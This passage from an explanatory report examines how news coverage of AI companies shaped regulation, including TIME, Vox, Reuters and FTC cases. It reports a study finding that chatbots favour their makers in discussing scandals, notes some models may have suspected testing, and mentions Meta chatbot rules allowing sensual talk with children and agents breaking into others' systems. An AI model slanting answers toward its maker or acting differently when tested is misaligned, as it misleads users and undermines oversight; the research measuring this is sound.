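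Likewise, the 1.86% figure for the environment in the studies of AI harms describes only news coverage. AI's actual effect on the environment could be large or small.

### How AI systems discuss their makers' controversies

Some readers now get their news through chatbots, and researchers use the same models to analyse news. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them.

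Finke and Casper collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, mostly from The New York Times and links posted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, using 25 prompts. One prompt asked how the user should change their behaviour towards the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable the answers were, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

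A simple average would be misleading, because some models are kinder to everyone and some scandals are milder than others. The researchers therefore estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to its own stories than both of these facts would predict. Here is an example with invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. Other companies' models average 0.50 on stories about companies other than xAI and 0.40 on stories about xAI, so xAI's stories lower the score by 0.10.
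2. xAI's models average 0.55 on stories about other companies, so an impartial xAI model should score about 0.45 on stories about xAI.
3. If xAI's models actually score 0.60 on those stories, their partiality is 0.15.

The real results were as follows.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
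| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, and there is none for the other three. On the five-point scale, the effect is about 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. A user would probably not notice the smaller effects in one conversation, but they could matter across millions of conversations.

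The paper's sample answers are more striking, but the researchers chose them because they were unusually favourable. In one, Anthropic's Claude discussed a customer who had waited more than a month for the company to fix a billing problem. Claude called this "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one" and recommended keeping the subscription.

The acknowledgements thank Nathan Calvin, whose organisation OpenAI had subpoenaed, and Garrison Lovely, another of the company's critics, for their ideas and feedback. Even if their input led to a harsh selection of stories about OpenAI, that would not by itself make OpenAI's models look partial, because models from every company discussed the same stories.

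The test doesn't show why the four companies' models behave this way. A company might train its models to protect its reputation deliberately, or by accident, for example by using text written by its own staff. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the tendency by itself. Records of how the companies trained the models would be the best evidence of the cause.

Some models may also have suspected they were being tested. In at least 23 answers, Claude doubted stories that broke after its training data ended, which could make it more dismissive of bad news about Anthropic. But the results barely changed when the researchers allowed for the models' different cutoff dates. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial, either because the models are improving, because newer ones are better at recognising a test, or by chance.

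Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work. Piper and Pearman used two. Allaham and colleagues used only GPT-4o, one of the 21 models in Finke and Casper's test, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack searched OpenAI's logs with an OpenAI model. The models that scored the answers in the test showed no favouritism, which is somewhat reassuring. But Finke and Casper did not identify which company's model wrote each answer, whereas the stories a model codes about OpenAI name the company.

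## Does the coverage change regulation?

Birhane and colleagues did not show that any of the tactics they counted had changed a rule. Journalists have similar difficulty showing that their own work changed one. If a newsroom publishes an exposé in May and a bill follows in September, the timing alone doesn't show that the exposé caused the bill.

The claim that a report changed regulation has four premises:

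1. The report gave officials facts they lacked.
2. Those facts made the issue a higher priority.
3. Officials then acted on it.
4. They would not have acted in the same way without the report.

Dates, letters and drafts can often settle the first three. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the report, so the best evidence on the last is usually whether officials were working on the issue before publication.

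### How an exposé reaches officials

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which subjects the public and officials treat as important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in a 1972 paper. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential election, and the answers closely matched the emphasis of the news. Editors could also have been following voters' concerns. Agenda-setting affects how important people think a subject is, not what they think should be done about it, so someone who reads a lot about AI may decide that it is important and that the government should leave it alone.

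*Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1991) used six American investigations to test what researchers call the mobilization model, in which an exposé angers the public and the public then forces officials to act. Many journalists assume this model is right. Reporters told the researchers about forthcoming stories, which gave them time to survey people before and after publication. Public opinion and policy did not consistently move together. Sometimes policy changed without any shift in public opinion, sometimes the public was outraged and policy stayed the same, and sometimes neither changed.

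Two of the research team's articles describe another route to policy change, collaboration between journalists and officials. *Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) reports an experiment built around a television report on fraud in home health care. Both the public and government policymakers came to see the issue as more important, but the researchers attributed the policy changes that followed to the journalists' work with government staff. *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1987) examines an investigation of toxic waste. The investigation had little effect on the public and more on policymakers, and the policy changes again came from collaboration.

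This is good evidence that reform doesn't require public anger, but weaker evidence about how often collaboration produces reform, because it covers only two subjects, home health care and toxic waste. Protess and colleagues interviewed more than 800 investigative journalists and concluded that collaboration was common, but frequent collaboration can still have little effect on what officials do. The research also dates from the 1980s, when a single television report could reach a much larger share of the public.

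A more recent study, *Everything Just Went Apeshit* (2020), reached a similar conclusion. It used in-depth interviews to examine a major exposé that looked like a clear example of the mobilization model. The reporters had worked to increase the story's impact, and the interactions between journalists and politicians that shaped the outcome had begun well before publication.

Reporters and congressional staff both benefit from sharing information before a story runs. A Senate aide who knows that a story is coming can prepare a hearing for the week when attention peaks, and the reporter gets an official response to write about. But a reporter who relies on a senator's staff has a reason to be less critical of the senator, and readers usually don't know about the relationship. The process can also become circular. Senator Grassley's letter to Sam Altman cited a Washington Post report that relied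 on a document from Grassley's own office, so the letter shouldn't be treated as a response to facts that the Post had uncovered.

### TIME's report and the EU's AI Act

On 20 June 2023, Perrigo published a report on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, based on documents from records requests. The European Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act six days earlier, so the report could influence only the negotiations that followed, which ended in a political agreement that December. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

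| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems high-risk by default | No | No |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Prevent illegal content; disclose copyrighted training material; assess risks | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | No separate tier | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and attack |
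| Exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions | Yes | Yes, with exceptions such as the profiling of individuals |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Even after reporters exposed OpenAI's lobbying, the final Act met the company's main request by not making general-purpose systems high-risk by default. It also kept the exemption that, according to Daniel Leufer of Access Now, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final text is stricter than Parliament's for the largest models, which must report serious incidents, and lighter for smaller ones, which no longer need a general risk assessment.

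TIME probably deserves little credit for the stricter parts. OpenAI had sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council nine months before TIME published it. Some members of Parliament may have learned of it from the magazine, but they had just voted for the outcome it described. The negotiators also faced other pressure. In November 2023, for example, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The tier for powerful models was part of the compromise that followed.

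No public document connects TIME's report to a clause in the Act. There is also none connecting OpenAI's White Paper to a change in Parliament's text, and claims about journalists' influence should meet the same standard as claims about lobbyists' influence. But the report let the public compare what OpenAI had asked for with what the law eventually required.

### From exit agreements to whistleblower laws

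Vox has a stronger claim to have influenced regulation, because Kelsey Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements, based on leaked contracts, gave officials facts they couldn't easily have obtained themselves.

Members of Congress took up the subject within months. On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI and asked him to confirm that the company would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Senator Grassley wrote on 1 August, and Senator Warren and Representative Trahan a week later. In September a Senate subcommittee heard from former insiders, including William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who had sat on its board.

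Piper's articles clearly contributed to this attention, but so did the employees' open letter and the whistleblowers' complaint to the securities regulator, which became public that June and July. Some of these people might have gone to Congress even if Vox had published nothing, though the public documents made their complaints much harder to dismiss.

Two pieces of legislation followed.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | California's SB 53 |
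|---|---|---|
| Stage | Bill that Grassley and other senators introduced in May 2025 | Signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| Who gets protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
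| To whom | Federal regulators, Congress or a manager | The state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager |
| Effect on contracts | An employee can't sign these rights away | A developer can't adopt or enforce a contract that prevents these reports |

Neither measure covers a person who gives documents to a reporter, so Piper's sources would still have been taking a risk. The measures also don't ban non-disparagement clauses in general, so a company could still ask a departing employee not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement left the employee free to report dangers to the authorities.

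The dates make it hard to credit Vox with the California provisions. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Piper's first article, and that bill already barred developers from preventing employees' reports to the attorney general. He would probably have proposed similar protections in his next bill without Vox's reporting.

Piper's reporting for Vox may still have raised the priority of the whistleblower provisions by making the problem vivid to lawmakers. In SB 1047 they were a small part of a bill about safety duties. When Wiener first set out SB 53 in early 2025, they were one of its two main parts, and he added the transparency rules later that year. But they had also been among the least disputed parts of SB 1047, and a legislator whose bill has just failed would naturally start with the parts that few people opposed.

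Grassley's bill is also hard to attribute to press coverage. He has written and supported whistleblower laws since the 1980s, so he needed evidence of a problem in the AI industry more than persuasion that whistleblowers deserve protection. OpenAI's whistleblowers had contacted his office directly.

A reporter could learn more from the analyses that California's legislative staff publish before committees vote on a bill. If the SB 53 analyses cited Piper's articles as a reason for the provisions, that would be direct evidence that the coverage mattered, though it wouldn't show that the provisions would have been left out without it.

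### Reuters and Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, as well as false medical information and some statements that demeaned people because of their race. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were mistakes and that it had removed them after Reuters asked.

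The official response began the next day.

| Date in 2025 | Official action |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry and demands Meta's drafts and the names of the people responsible |
| 25 August | 44 state attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, orders seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots |
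| 16 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing at which parents describe harm to their children |

Hawley's inquiry into Meta is the clearest case of coverage leading to official action. Meta's document was secret and Hawley relied on Reuters' account of it, so he could hardly have demanded the drafts that week without the article.

The FTC's orders are harder to attribute to the Reuters report. They went to Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, but also to five companies that had nothing to do with Meta's document (Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI). Concern about chatbots and children had been growing for at least a year. A mother had sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over her son's suicide, and another family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, less than two weeks after the report. The FTC might have started a study anyway, though the report probably made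 it easier to justify quickly. A dated draft of the orders would help settle the question, especially if it was older than the article.

The FTC's inquiry also created no new rules. The agency used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect any company of breaking the law. California adopted a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, that October, but legislators had introduced it in January, seven months before Horwitz's article. In late October, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. That bill is a more plausible result of the summer's events, but the lawsuits and the parents' testimony influenced it too.

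Meta itself made the fastest change, removing the passages in response to the reporter's questions alone, before the article appeared. Readers might overlook this kind of influence because the rule was already gone when they learned of it.

### A veto, and an investigation that began too early

A bill can also fail despite heavy coverage. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. Developers who neglected these duties could have faced lawsuits if serious harm followed. National newspapers, technology sites and newsletters covered the bill for months. The legislature passed it by a wide margin in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

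Few state bills get as much attention as this one did, so a lack of priority was not the problem. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several members of Congress had also opposed it. Coverage of such a dispute publicises both sides' arguments, including claims that Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely considered misleading enough to investigate.

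The veto of SB 1047 shows that heavy coverage doesn't guarantee a law, but it is weaker evidence on whether coverage makes one more likely. The bill might have died in committee if nobody had written about it. After the veto, Newsom set up an expert group on AI policy, which recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that drew on the group's work. Reporters had helped the public follow the argument over the first bill, and that argument probably shaped the second.

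The FTC's investigation of AI companies in 2026 is a different kind of counterexample. It became public in late September, after a summer of reports about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, coverage of the disclosure can't have started the investigation, though it may have affected what the FTC asked next.

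Earlier reporting, for example on chatbots and children, might still have contributed to the FTC's decision to investigate. The internal request to open the investigation would show the agency's original reasons, but agencies rarely release such documents during an investigation.

### Do officials cite journalism?

If officials get facts from news reporting, some trace of it should appear in their rulemaking records. Two recent studies look at parts of the rulemaking process, but neither measures how often officials cite news stories.

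*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that people send to US federal agencies, which must usually invite and consider public comments before making a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, and classified 26,540 citations in them.

| Type of source | Citations | Share |
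|---|---|---|
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19% |
| News articles | 3,497 | 13% |
| Laws and court cases | 1,678 | 6% |
| Other websites, including company blogs and social media | 10,906 | 41% |

News articles therefore reach regulators regularly, about two for every three research articles. The true number may be higher, because the count excludes articles that people attached to their comments. But the researchers identified most news articles by web address, using a list of 11,520 news sites, so the count doesn't distinguish an investigation based on leaked documents from a story about a product launch or an opinion piece by an executive.

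The figures also cover only what commenters cited, not what officials read or believed. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect on regulators, partly because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Even a citation by an agency would be weak evidence of influence, because agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also mention a survey in which former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which most news stories don't provide.

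Lawmakers can also question witnesses directly. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators repeated three ideas the industry promoted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

In her best example, Altman said at the first hearing that AI tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without saying that this was still only a hope. He may not have got the idea from Altman, since many people were making similar claims.

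Another example is weaker. Leach notes that William Dally of Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both compared AI to a genie that no one can put back in the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker could not have been repeating Dally's testimony. Leach also writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She places 11 of the 21 witnesses she lists in the industry, including two professors, and describes two more as formerly in it, which is a majority but not an overwhelming one.

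The heads of two media trade groups and the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast testified at one of the hearings, a session on the future of journalism. They represented businesses with an interest in how AI companies use their articles, so their testimony doesn't show that senators relied on reporters' investigations.

Leach did not count references to news stories, but the transcripts are public, so another researcher could easily search them for the names of newspapers and reporters. They could then check whether each senator used the story to ask a question, to support a proposal or only as an opening remark. Letters to companies may be more promising, since Hawley, for example, opened his inquiry with Reuters' findings. Journalism may matter more when officials decide what to investigate than when they draft rules, because by then they also have industry submissions,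 academic research and their own staff's analysis.

### Scandals and slow problems

One objection to relying on journalism is that it favors scandals. A secret document about children is a more obvious story than a committee gradually weakening a technical standard, even if the standard affects more people.

Research on environmental regulation only partly supports this objection. *Getting the Message Out* compared the EPA's actions in one year with their coverage in two national newspapers. The newspapers missed many of the actions but covered those that affected the public most directly. If AI coverage is similar, reporters will notice a rule that affects millions of people's jobs or medical care. They are more likely to miss details with an indirect effect, such as the exact wording of a reporting requirement, and lobbyists often work hardest on those details.

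Slow problems can also become political issues without an exposé. Sledge described growing public anger in 2026 about data centres and AI's threat to jobs, as the AI super PACs cut back their election spending. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". People living near a proposed data centre can learn about it from a planning notice or a neighbour. Local reporting probably helped them organise, but the anger did not depend on a leaked document.

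Campaign groups can keep pressing an issue after reporters move on. *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, published by the investigative journalism network GIJN, quotes the journalism scholar Mark Lee Hunter as saying that "there is no change without civil society pushing it". SB 53 fits this view, since Encode and other groups sponsored the bill and lobbied for it throughout a legislative session. Hawley's inquiry fits less well, because he opened it the day after the Reuters report. Hunter's claim seems more accurate for laws, which take months of work, than for inquiries, which one senator can start with a letter.

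The response also depends on the government. An editor in India told GIJN that getting officials to act on a story is much harder than it was 20 years ago. Most of the cases here come from the United States, where a senator from either party can gain attention by investigating a technology company.

### Can coverage lead to the wrong rules?

A more serious objection is that coverage can direct officials' attention to the wrong part of a problem. After the Reuters report, the inquiries reasonably concentrated on children, but Meta's document also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, which could harm adults too. Mistakes in a story, or in how officials read it, can also enter the official record. For example, Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI's former employees would lose their equity, when Piper had said only that they could.

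However, lawmakers don't always focus on what the coverage emphasizes. Most of the public anger about OpenAI's exit agreements concerned the threat to equity and the ban on criticism. SB 53 and the federal bill instead contain protections for employees who report dangers to the authorities. This arguably addresses a more important problem, since ordinary confidentiality agreements can discourage such reports too.

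But SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would probably not have protected a Meta employee who told the attorney general about the chatbot rules for children. California's general whistleblower law might have applied, but only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the rules were illegal.
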